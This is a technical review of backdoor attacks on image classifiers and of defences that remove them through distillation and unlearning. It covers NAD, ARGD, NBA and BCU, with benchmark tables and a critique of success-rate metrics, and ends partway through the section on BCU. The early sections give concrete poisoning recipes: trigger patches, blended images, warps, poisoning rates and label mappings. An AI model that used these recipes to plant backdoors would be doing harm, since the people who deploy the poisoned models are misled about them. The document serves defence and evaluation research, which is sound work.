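# Removing backdoors from image classifiers by knowledge distillation and unlearning

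## What a backdoor is and how its removal is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image, outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest probability. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. It makes the classifier misclassify images carrying a particular mark, called the trigger, as a class the attacker chose, called the target class. On images without the trigger, a backdoored classifier does about as well as one without a backdoor, so its performance on them gives the owner no reason to suspect it.

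In *BadNets*, the standard demonstration of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network on US street signs to classify a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding altered images to a dataset that someone else trains on, or by training the model and handing over the finished weights. Either way, defenders usually have too little trusted data to train a good replacement from scratch, so they try to repair the model they have.

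### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker picks 2,500 of the training images at random, paints a 3×3 white square in the same corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The victim then trains a network on the whole set as usual. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a trigger of this kind on 5% of CIFAR-10, and the trained network classified 97.4% of triggered images as the target class.

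Nothing in the training procedure has to change for this to work. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, write the victim's training objective as a sum of two losses, one for each task the network is learning:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[L(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[L(f_\theta(x_b), y_b)\big]$$

Here $x_b$ is an image with the trigger and $y_b$ is the attacker's label. The 2,500 poisoned images show cats, ships and trucks and share only the square, so detecting it is the easiest way to fit their labels. Doing so barely affects how the network classifies clean images, which rarely contain the square. In a backdoored network for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

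The same digit experiments show why ordinary testing misses a backdoor. Across 90 attacks, one for each pair of source and target digits, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. At most 0.09% of digits with the trigger did not receive the attacker's label.

The poisoning rate is the share of all training images that the attacker altered, 5% in the example above. Some papers define it differently. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones, so 5% becomes 5.3% and 10% becomes 11.1%.

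Besides CIFAR-10, the dataset that turns up most often in removal experiments is GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with 39,209 training and 12,630 test images. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, trained the same mid-sized network on each without any attack and got 93.65% of test images right on CIFAR-10 and 98.11% on GTSRB. Three triggers recur as well:

- **BadNets** pastes a small fixed patch, such as the white square, over part of the image.
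- **Blend** mixes a whole second picture faintly into the image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a Hello Kitty cartoon $k$ and the formula $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where a small $\alpha$ makes the cartoon hard to see.
- **WaNet** adds no picture at all. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field, and they also train on other warps with correct labels so that only the chosen warp opens the backdoor.

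### One target or several

Nguyen and Tran have a compact notation for what the attacker wants. A clean image $x$ of class $y$ should still give $f(x) = y$, while the triggered version should give $f(B(x)) = c(y)$. The function $B$ adds the trigger, and $c$ picks the target class. Changing $c$, or using several versions of $B$, produces four layouts:

- **One trigger, one target.** The white square always leads to "airplane". Papers often call this all-to-one.
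- **Several triggers, one target.** The white square, the Hello Kitty blend and the warp all lead to "airplane".
- **Several triggers, each with its own target.** The square leads to "airplane", the blend to "cat", the warp to "ship".
- **One trigger, with a target that depends on the true class.** In the usual all-to-all version, $c(y) = (y+1) \bmod K$ for $K$ classes numbered from 0. With CIFAR-10's class order, the white square turns a cat into a deer and a truck into an airplane.

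An attack is multi-target when it has more than one target class. It can use several triggers with different targets, or one trigger whose target depends on the source class. Ten triggers that all lead to "airplane" are still a single-target attack. Some attacks mix these types. Li and colleagues, for example, assign all-to-all or random labels to as many as ten triggers. Wang and colleagues sort the source classes into groups and give each group its own target, so one trigger can have any number of targets from two to all $K$.

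The two multi-target layouts differ in how hard they are to learn. Where each trigger has its own target, the network can learn a separate shortcut for each trigger, as simple as the one for the white square. Wang and colleagues regard such an attack as several all-to-one attacks combined, and say that some single-target defences can work against it. A class-dependent target is harder to learn because the network has to detect the trigger and also identify the image's true class.

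Measured success rates reflect that extra difficulty. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, found that the success rate of an all-to-all attack could not exceed the network's accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 85.02% and clean accuracy was 86.38%. Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the training images and got 87.8% success with one target and 43.8% with ten. For years this difficulty made all-to-all attacks look like a minor threat, which helps explain why so many defences were built and tested against only one target.

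### Distillation and unlearning

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the form that most later work builds on, as a way to compress large models into small ones. The student learns from both the correct label and the teacher's probabilities for every class, called soft outputs. These probabilities carry information that the label lacks. For example, if the teacher gives an image high probabilities for two classes, the image probably lies near the boundary between them (*On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, 2019).

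A well-trained teacher is often so confident that the smaller probabilities almost vanish. Dividing the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ brings them back:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the raw scores for cat, dog and truck are 8, 4 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At $T=4$ they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can now see that the image looks more like a dog than a truck. Writing $H$ for cross-entropy (a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from the ones it should match), the student's loss is

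$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(T),\,p^{\text{student}}(T)\big) + \lambda\,H\big(y,\,p^{\text{student}}(1)\big)$$

The first term rewards agreement with the teacher and the second rewards the correct label $y$. The factor $T^2$ compensates for raising the temperature, which shrinks the first term's gradients by roughly the same factor. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low weight $\lambda$ on the labels, and a student can learn from unlabelled images alone. In many variants, the student matches the teacher's internal features as well as, or instead of, its outputs.

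A defender wants the student to copy the teacher's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. Using the backdoored model as the teacher and training only on clean images may achieve this, because the trigger never appears, but the student could in principle still learn the backdoor from the teacher's soft outputs. In one of Hinton's experiments, a student trained without any images of handwritten 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set once the researchers corrected a single bias term. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's soft outputs on other digits. A defender can also start from a cleaner teacher. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) creates one by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored model on clean images.

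Unlearning edits the trained model directly so that it loses a particular behaviour. A defender who has triggered images can train in reverse on the attacker's labels, for example by raising the loss on a triggered cat image labelled "airplane". The defender can also train normally on the same image with its true label, "cat". Reverse training needs no true labels, but the loss has no upper limit, so the defender has to stop training or cap the loss before it damages the rest of the model. With either method, defenders usually mix in clean images to protect accuracy. A defender with no triggered images must first find something to unlearn, either by reconstructing the trigger or, as Zeng and colleagues do, by repeatedly searching for a change that makes the model misclassify many images and training the model to resist it.

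### What the defender has to work with

Which of these methods a defender can use depends on what they have access to. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes defenders who can inspect the model's internals or its training data from those who can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Repair also depends on the kind of data the defender has.

| The defender holds | Distillation | Unlearning |
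|---|---|---|
| Weights and labelled clean images | Yes, on outputs or internal features, with labels as a second signal | Yes, after reconstructing a trigger or searching for a harmful change |
| Weights and unlabelled clean images | Yes, from the teacher's outputs or features alone | Possible if the model's own answers on clean images replace the labels |
| Weights and the poisoned training data | Yes, on the images that a filter judges clean | Yes, directly on the images that a filter judges poisoned |
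| Weights and no images | Only on images the defender generates | Only on images the defender generates; pruning is an alternative |
| Answers to queries, plus some images | Yes, into a new student | No, because the defender cannot edit the model |

The first row shows the usual assumption. Dunnett and colleagues, who compare sixteen repair methods, give the defender the weights, a small clean set and no triggered images. *Neural Attention Distillation* uses 5% of the training data as its clean set, or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues use clean sets ranging from 5,000 images down to 100.

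Among the 32 defences that Wu and colleagues catalogue, most of those that repair a finished model need the model and some clean images. A few need less. CLP, for instance, uses only the model's weights to score each neuron, then prunes the suspicious ones. It uses neither distillation nor unlearning, but it shows that a defender with no data still has an option.

### Three scores

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. It measures what a repair cost.

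Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's intended class. In an all-to-all attack, the intended class depends on the image's true class. If the attack maps cats to deer, for example, a triggered cat image counts only if the model classifies it as a deer.

Robust accuracy is the share of triggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Suppose a repair lowers ASR from 100% to 5% but robust accuracy reaches only 60%. The trigger now rarely produces the attacker's target class, but 35% of triggered images are still assigned to some other wrong class, as when a stop sign is classified as a yield sign. If no test image truly belongs to the target class, ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of images assigned to other wrong classes. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that this remainder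 tended to grow with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 through GTSRB to datasets with 100 and 200 classes.

They also report a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(0,\text{drop in ASR}) - \max(0,\text{drop in clean accuracy}) + 1\big)$$

Doing nothing scores 0.5, and cutting ASR from 100% to zero with no loss of clean accuracy scores 1. The formula leaves out robust accuracy, and it can give a broken model too high a score. A repair that cuts ASR from 100% to zero but lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 10% scores 0.585, which is better than leaving the model alone.

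### The ASR to expect when there is no backdoor

A repaired model is unlikely to reach an ASR of zero, because every classifier makes mistakes and some of them assign images to the target class by chance. The remaining ASR also depends on whether the test includes images that already belong to the target class, and papers differ on this.

If the target class is airplane, a model that labels an airplane with a white square as an airplane is correct. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) counts only images "incorrectly classified as the target class", so such an image cannot add to the ASR. The attack setting in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) likewise concerns triggered images "from all other classes". Chen and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of triggered images classified as the target, and their definition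 does not exclude images that already belong to the target class.

Take a model with no backdoor, $K$ equally common classes and accuracy $A$ on the triggered images, and assume that its errors fall evenly on the wrong classes. Each wrong class then receives a share $(1-A)/(K-1)$ of the images. In an all-to-all test, every image has exactly one wrong class as its target, so

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1-A}{K-1}$$

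A single-target test that leaves out target-class images gives the same result. With ten classes and 80% accuracy, it is 0.2/9, or about 2.2%.

If the single-target test includes target-class images, they make up $1/K$ of the total and the model gets a share $A$ of them right. Every one of those correct answers counts as a success for the attacker:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{K}A + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1-A}{K-1} = \frac{1}{K}$$

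The accuracy cancels out. With ten classes the answer is 10% whether the model is excellent or useless.

Zeng and colleagues use these $1/K$ values, 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on GTSRB, as the random-guessing level that a good repair should approach. This benchmark is fair when the test includes target-class images but far too lenient when it excludes them. Without those images, a GTSRB model with 98% accuracy should have an ASR of about 0.05%, so a result of 2.3% would be nearly fifty times the expected rate. GTSRB's classes also differ in size, so when target-class images are included, an accurate model's expected ASR is close to the target class's share of the test set, which may be well above or below 2.3%.

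A repair can break a model completely and still give it an ASR of zero, the best possible score. If the repaired model gives the same answer to every image, its clean accuracy on ten equally sized classes is 10%. In a single-target test, its ASR is 100% if that answer is the target class and zero otherwise.

This failure is harder to see when ASR is averaged over several targets. Suppose a test uses $N$ equally weighted targets, and the model gives one of them as its answer for every image. Its ASR is 100% for that target and zero for the others, so the average is $1/N$. With seven targets that is 14.3%, which looks like a fairly successful repair. For an all-to-all attack on ten classes, the ASR is 10%, because the model's fixed answer is the target for one image in ten.

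| Test, with K = 10 | ASR, no backdoor, A = 0.8 | ASR, same answer to every image |
|---|---|---|
| One target, target-class images left out | 2.2% | 100% or 0% |
| One target, target-class images included | 10% | 100% or 0% |
| Seven targets, target-class images left out | 2.2% | 14.3% on average, or 0% if the answer is not a target |
| All-to-all | 2.2% | 10% |

In 2021, Zeng and colleagues tested several defences, including differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single training image. On GTSRB it left clean accuracy at around 6%. ASR was 100% for five of the seven single-target attacks but 5.70% for the all-to-all attack. Clean accuracy in the all-to-all case was 5.87%, which suggests that ASR was low because the network gave almost every image the same answer, not because the defence had nearly removed the backdoor.

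The formulas are only a rough guide, since real errors are not spread evenly. Classifiers confuse cats with dogs much more often than cats with trucks, so an attack that turns cats into dogs starts from a higher baseline. The trigger can also cause errors by itself. When Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on signs and showed them to a network trained on clean data, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. Where the data allow it, a better baseline is the one in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which trains a network on clean data and runs it on the same triggered test images as the repaired model.

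## Distilling from a fine-tuned copy of the same model

Distillation needs a teacher, and the owner of a backdoored model rarely has a clean one. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), introduced by Li and colleagues in 2021, makes the teacher from the backdoored model itself. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model, which means training it a little further on clean images with correct labels. The defender then trains the original to match the copy's internal features, and keeps the original.

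### How NAD works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the backdoored model and fine-tune the copy on the clean set. This copy is the teacher. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 2,500 clean images and ten epochs (passes through the clean set).
2. Freeze the teacher, and take the original backdoored model as the student.
3. Feed the same clean images to both networks. Train the student to predict the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.
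4. Stop after a few epochs and keep the student.

An attention map summarises where in the image a layer is active. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned feature appears at each position. For a layer $l$ with channels $F_1^l, \dots, F_C^l$, NAD squares every value and adds the channels together:

$$A(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i^l|^2$$

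Squaring makes strong activations stand out. Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, with values (1, 1, 0, 0) for an ordinary feature and (0, 0, 0, 3) for a feature that detects a trigger in the last position. Summing the squares across channels gives the attention map (1, 1, 0, 9). Scaled to length one, it becomes (0.11, 0.11, 0, 0.99), so almost all the attention is on the trigger. Without squaring, it would be (0.30, 0.30, 0, 0.90).

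The distillation loss is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, after scaling both to length one:

$$L_{\text{NAD}}^l = \left\| \frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

The student's full loss combines this with the usual cross-entropy on the labels:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ H\big(y, f_S(x)\big) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} L_{\text{NAD}}^l \Big]$$

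The number $\beta$ sets the weight given to matching the teacher relative to getting the labels right. The original experiments use WideResNet-16-1, a small network with three groups of layers. NAD compares the maps at the end of each group, so $K = 3$.

### The original results

Li and colleagues tested five single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 and a sixth, Refool, on GTSRB. Besides BadNets and Blend, the CIFAR-10 attacks were Trojan, which computes its trigger from a trained network; a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels; and SIG, which overlays faint stripes. Refool adds a reflection like one in a window.

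| Attack | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, NAD | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 4.77% | 85.65% | 81.17% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.76% | 19.63% | 81.24% | 79.16% |
| Blend | 99.97% | 36.60% | 4.04% | 84.95% | 81.68% |
| Clean-label | 99.21% | 75.08% | 9.18% | 82.43% | 80.34% |
| SIG | 99.91% | 9.18% | 2.52% | 84.36% | 81.95% |
| Refool | 95.16% | 14.38% | 3.18% | 82.38% | 80.73% |
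| Average | 99.04% | 37.36% | 7.22% | 83.50% | 80.83% |

NAD beat fine-tuning on every attack, with about the same loss of accuracy. But it needed a reasonable amount of data. When it had 1% of the training set instead of 5%, the average ASR after NAD was 35.93%, and with 20% it was close to zero.

These figures are probably close to the best NAD can do, because the researchers chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, whereas a real defender doesn't know which attack they face.

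### Why matching features can remove more than fine-tuning

NAD works better than fine-tuning even though it never uses the trigger, partly because fine-tuning has little to correct. The backdoored model already classifies most clean images correctly, and the features that detect the trigger are mostly inactive on those images, so further training may hardly change them. NAD's attention term makes the student reproduce, at three depths, the shift that fine-tuning caused in the teacher's pattern of activity, even on images the student already classifies correctly.

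Li and colleagues give two reasons for matching attention maps rather than raw channels. First, a trigger's effect may be spread thinly over many channels, and summing the channels combines it. Second, the sum mixes backdoor features with ordinary ones, so they argue that correcting it can change backdoor features even when clean images don't activate them. However, the correction can only reach features that clean images activate at least weakly. Each channel's value $F$ enters the sum as $F^2$, whose derivative is $2F$, so a channel whose value is exactly zero gets no correction through its own term.

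Matching raw channels on BadNets left the attack success rate (ASR) at 98.44%, while matching attention maps brought it down to 3.81%. Clean accuracy differed by less than a percentage point between the two runs.

NAD may also work partly by badly disrupting the network and then rebuilding it on clean data. In one BadNets run, the student's clean accuracy fell from 85.86% to 47.25% after the first epoch, and ASR fell to 1.36%. By the second epoch, accuracy was back to 77.91% and ASR had risen to 9.81%. After five epochs, accuracy was 81.55% and ASR was 4.21%. Other methods cause this kind of disruption on purpose by resetting some of the student's weights.

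The same experiment indicates how noisy these measurements are. The researchers also tried averaging the channels instead of adding them, which only divides the map by $C$. Scaling the map to length one removes this factor, so the two versions have the same loss. Yet without squaring, averaging left an ASR of 12.28% after five epochs, while adding left 6.89%. Chance or small details of the code can apparently produce a gap of five points, which is larger than many of the improvements that later papers report.

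### Does the teacher pass the backdoor on?

The main objection to NAD is that its teacher comes from the backdoored model. Dunnett and colleagues point out that if fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor, it's unclear why distilling from the fine-tuned model should. In the extreme case where fine-tuning changes nothing, the teacher and student are identical, so the attention loss starts at zero and penalises the student for moving away from the backdoored model's behaviour. This is worse than having no teacher. When Li and colleagues tried something close to this, with the original backdoored model as the teacher and the fine-tuned copy as the student, ASR fell only slightly.

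However, their main results show that the teacher doesn't have to be clean. Fine-tuning left the ASR above 70% on both the Trojan and clean-label attacks, but NAD reduced it to 19.63% and 9.18%, respectively. They also tested a BadNets trigger placed at the centre of the image, where the object usually is, so that attention on the trigger would look normal. Fine-tuning left an ASR of 90.77%, and NAD left 5.83%. It seems to be enough for fine-tuning to improve the teacher, even if only slightly.

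A defender can also avoid the problem by training the teacher from scratch on the clean set, so that it never sees a triggered image. Li and colleagues tried five such teachers of different sizes against BadNets. With only 2,500 training images, the teachers reached just 61% to 65% accuracy. They still lowered the student's ASR to between 2.95% and 4.68%, but the student's accuracy was 74.5% to 79.1%, compared with 81.17% when the fine-tuned teacher was used. Even with 20% of the training data, the teacher trained from scratch lowered ASR by only 0.15 points more than the fine-tuned teacher did, and it reduced accuracy by 2.5 points more.

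Later tests support the objection more than the original ones did. In 2024, Dunnett and colleagues ran NAD and plain fine-tuning on 288 combinations of attack, dataset, network and poisoning rate, with clean sets of 2, 10 or 100 images per class. NAD did about as well as fine-tuning overall, but its loss of accuracy varied more. *TARE* (2026) reports a case where fine-tuning mostly failed, leaving an average ASR of 37% on BadNets, and NAD did worse, leaving 48%.

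Research on ordinary distillation, where the student starts without the backdoor, offers limited reassurance about NAD. *BackWeak* (2025) describes the transfer of a backdoor from teacher to student as "fundamentally delicate" when the attacker doesn't know the student's training data, though it also presents an attack that does transfer. In NAD, the student has the backdoor from the start, so the backdoor can survive even if the teacher doesn't transmit it.

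Some of the backdoor may survive even when the original trigger's attack success rate (ASR) is low. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), NAD cut that rate to between 7.86% and 10.43% across four attacks on CIFAR-10, but alternative triggers still succeeded 63% to 85% of the time on the repaired models. A low ASR on one trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The alternative triggers' success doesn't by itself prove that the old backdoor remains, since carefully chosen patterns can also fool networks that were never poisoned.

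### Two extensions: ARGD and NBA

Two later methods keep NAD's fine-tuned teacher and change what the student has to match.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, argue that NAD ignores how attention changes from one depth to another. Their method, ARGD, treats each attention map as a node in a graph and the distance between two maps (resized to match) as an edge. The student's loss has four parts:

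$$L = H(y, f_S(x)) + L_{\text{node}} + L_{\text{edge}} + L_{\text{embedding}}$$

The node loss compares the student's and teacher's maps one by one, as in NAD. The edge loss trains the student so that any two of its maps differ by as much as the same two maps in the teacher. The embedding loss compares every student map with every teacher map, using learned weights for how much each pair counts. The published formula has no $\beta$ to tune.

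Across six single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% clean data, ARGD reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.41%, compared with 5.70% for NAD. Clean accuracy was 80.38% for ARGD and 79.04% for NAD. Most of the improvement in ASR came from the edge loss, which lowered it to 3.03%. ARGD's advantage was clearest with 1% clean data, where its accuracy was 76.57% and NAD's dropped to 64.06%.

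In the same paper, plain fine-tuning left a surprisingly low average ASR of 6.29%. Li and colleagues had reported 37.36% for attacks of the same six types on the same network. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher for another ten epochs, so it had about as much training in total as NAD. On this evidence, matching attention maps at the same depth improves on extra fine-tuning by only 0.6 points.

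Ying and Wu (2023), in *NBA*, make a bigger change. Their method, neural behaviour alignment, has the student match three things. One is the Gram matrix of each layer:

$$G_{ij}^l = \sum_{k} F_{ik}^l F_{jk}^l$$

Here $k$ runs over the positions in the grid, so $G_{ij}$ is large when features $i$ and $j$ are active in the same places. The Gram matrix records which features are active together but not where, while an attention map records where a layer is active but not which features were responsible. The student also matches the change in the Gram matrix from each layer to the next, and the teacher's soft outputs at temperature 5.

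NBA's second idea speaks more directly to the objection about the teacher. For each clean image $x$, the defender searches for a small change $\delta$ that makes the student misclassify it. Because the backdoor is an easy route to a wrong answer, this search often finds a change that activates the same features as the real trigger. The student then receives $x + \delta$ while the teacher receives the unaltered $x$, and the student has to match the teacher:

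$$L = H(y, f_S(x)) + \alpha\Big( L_{\text{match}}\big(T(x), S(x)\big) + \beta\, L_{\text{match}}\big(T(x), S(x+\delta)\big) \Big)$$

The teacher receives only clean images, so nothing activates its backdoor if it still has one. Its outputs can therefore serve as correct targets for the student on images that trigger the student's backdoor. This makes NBA partly an unlearning method. Defences that use no teacher rely on the same kind of search.

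In Ying and Wu's tests on the usual six attacks, the averages were:

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.57% | 81.08% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.45% | 80.07% |
| NAD | 4.68% | 80.17% |
| ARGD | 2.77% | 80.28% |
| NBA | 1.52% | 81.14% |

Training only on the altered images gave an ASR of 0.53%, but clean accuracy fell to 77.24%. Training only on the unaltered images gave an ASR of 2.55% and clean accuracy of 83.91%. Replacing the altered images with real triggered ones barely helped (the ASR was 1.38%), which suggests that the search finds good substitutes for the trigger. With 1% clean data, NBA did worse than ARGD.

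The ranking among the best methods means little. ARGD and NBA both have attack success rates around 2.2%, the rate expected from a ten-class model with 80% accuracy and no backdoor, so a one-point difference between them is almost no evidence of which removes more of the backdoor. The comparisons also all use the same small network, and most use CIFAR-10.

### When the student's accuracy collapses

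Zeng and colleagues tested NAD in 2021 as a competitor to their own method and got much worse results. Their attacks included two "invisible" triggers, which limit either the number of pixels changed ($\ell_0$) or the overall size of the change ($\ell_2$), and a "smooth" trigger without the sharp patterns that detectors look for. Before the repair, clean accuracy was about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 97% to 98% on GTSRB, and every ASR was above 98%. After NAD, the single-target results were:

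| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.72% | 11.66% | 15.19% | 9.08% |
| Blend | 77.48% | 13.02% | 47.71% | 18.48% |
| $\ell_0$ invisible | 65.08% | 7.22% | 17.41% | 1.20% |
| $\ell_2$ invisible | 43.18% | 12.56% | 15.50% | 1.16% |
| Smooth | 77.22% | 54.38% | 10.06% | 0.70% |
| Trojan square | 51.86% | 7.84% | 23.31% | 14.68% |
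| Trojan watermark | 56.84% | 0.82% | 11.16% | 13.62% |

On CIFAR-10, NAD either removed most of the backdoor with a moderate loss of accuracy, removed it but left the model too inaccurate to use, or (with the smooth trigger) left more than half of it in place. On GTSRB, it made the model too inaccurate to use every time. The low ASRs there are not evidence that the defence worked, because the models no longer recognise most signs.

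Zeng and colleagues blame preprocessing, since they used NAD's published code, which randomly mirrors the training images. Mirroring is harmless for a picture of a cat, but it turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign. This is a real problem, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation, because mirroring turns one class into another for only a few pairs of signs. NAD's own settings also include mirroring, and clean accuracy in its GTSRB test fell only from 82.38% to 80.73%.

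Several other differences could have contributed. Zeng and colleagues used a small VGG, a plainer network than the one in the original NAD paper. They also trained the teacher and the student for 20 epochs each, whereas the original paper used ten and warned that the student starts to overfit to its partly repaired teacher if training continues for 20. They also poisoned 20% of the training images. For the Trojan watermark, clean accuracy after NAD was only 56.84% at that rate, compared with 79.74% at 5% and 80.92% at 0.5%, though ASR at 0.5% was 28.6%.

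The loss weight may also explain the collapse on GTSRB. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) includes a search over NAD's weight that shows a similar collapse. For five of six attacks, accuracy was about 97% at weights of 500 and 1,000 but between 6% and 10% at 10,000. For Blend, the lower weights preserved accuracy but left the ASR above 99%, while the highest weight removed the backdoor but made the model unusable.

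Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so these tests probably understate what NAD can do. They still show how poorly NAD may do when a defender runs the published settings on a new network or dataset. BadNets on CIFAR-10 is the easiest case to compare across papers. *TARE* gives results for two set-ups, one of which uses BackdoorBench, the testing framework of Wu and colleagues.

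| Test | Network | Poisoning rate | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | 10% | 17.18% | 4.77% |
| Xia and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | 20% | 4.56% | 3.29% |
| Ying and Wu | WideResNet-16-1 | 10% | 6.46% | 3.55% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Small VGG | 20% | – | 11.66% |
| *TARE*, using BackdoorBench | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 10% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| *TARE*, own set-up | ResNet-18 | 5% | 37% | 48% |

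NAD's ASR goes from 1.4% to 48% between the last two rows, although both use the same defence settings. It rises and falls with the ASR for fine-tuning. Where fine-tuning works, NAD works about as well or slightly better, and the large advantage reported in the original paper has not been reproduced on this attack.

### Choosing the settings

The teacher is usually the fine-tuned copy, and its quality depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) compares starting rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for this stage. A rate of 0.1 reduced accuracy too much and 0.001 left the backdoor in place, so the experiments used 0.01, whereas NAD's inventors had used 0.1. A teacher trained from scratch makes more sense when the clean set is large, or when the defender cares more about removing the backdoor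 than about a few points of accuracy.

The safest choice is to match attention maps at the end of every main group of layers, as NAD does. In the backdoored networks Li and colleagues examined, the attention maps focused on the trigger in all three groups, and NAD's effect was clearest in the deepest one.

The loss weight is harder to choose. Li and colleagues recommend raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, on the grounds that a higher $\beta$ always removes more of the backdoor. Results on VGGFace2, a dataset of faces, from *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* show how this can go wrong:

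| $\beta$ | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, clean accuracy | 89.79% | 78.10% | 76.62% | 83.82% | 87.29% | 47.53% |
| BadNets, ASR | 97.11% | 68.97% | 10.25% | 0% | 0.36% | 0.27% |
| WaNet, clean accuracy | 82.98% | 80.69% | 84.27% | 26.87% | 20.71% | 75.10% |
| WaNet, ASR | 66.10% | 4.41% | 15.98% | 0.06% | 1.88% | 0.54% |

Suppose a defender facing BadNets raises $\beta$ until accuracy falls more than ten points below its value at the first setting. Accuracy drops by almost twelve points at $\beta = 30$, so they would go back to 10 and keep a model with an ASR of 97%. The best setting was 60, but Dunnett and colleagues note that a defender without triggered images can't measure ASR and so can't tune for it. The defender also can't reuse a value from another dataset, since the same study searched between 5,000 and 10,000 on ImageNet. Trying the whole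 range is better than stopping at the first drop, but it only shows which settings preserve accuracy.

Augmentation randomly changes training images and should leave their correct labels unchanged, which rules out mirroring for traffic signs. Augmentation can also partly remove a backdoor by itself if it happens to resemble the trigger. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning with Cutout, which blanks out a random square, lowered the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 28.17% but left that of SIG, which uses a striped trigger, at 99.95%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't rely on this effect.

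Li and colleagues suggest ending the distillation once accuracy on held-out clean images stops improving, which took about five epochs in their tests. If it ended much earlier, the student's accuracy would still be recovering. Repeating the procedure five times didn't lower ASR further, and in some cases ASR rose by about two points.

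## Distilling into a new or partly reset student

NAD starts with the whole backdoor in the student's weights and needs labelled images to make a teacher. Other methods reset some or all of the student's weights, then use the backdoored model itself as the teacher, on images without the trigger. Those images don't activate the backdoor, so the student learns mostly normal behaviour from the teacher's outputs. However, if something in the images resembles the trigger, the student can learn the backdoor as well.

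### Resetting part of the student

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, introduced the simplest version, BCU. It has four steps:

1. Copy the backdoored model. The original is the teacher and the copy is the student.
2. In each layer of the student, replace a random share of the weights with fresh random values.
3. Feed unlabelled clean images to both networks, and train the student to match the teacher's softened probabilities.
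4. Keep the student. The experiments trained it for 100 epochs.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For classes $k$ and temperature $T$,

$$L = \sum_k p_k^{\text{teacher}}(T)\,\log\frac{p_k^{\text{teacher}}(T)}{p_k^{\text{student}}(T)}$$

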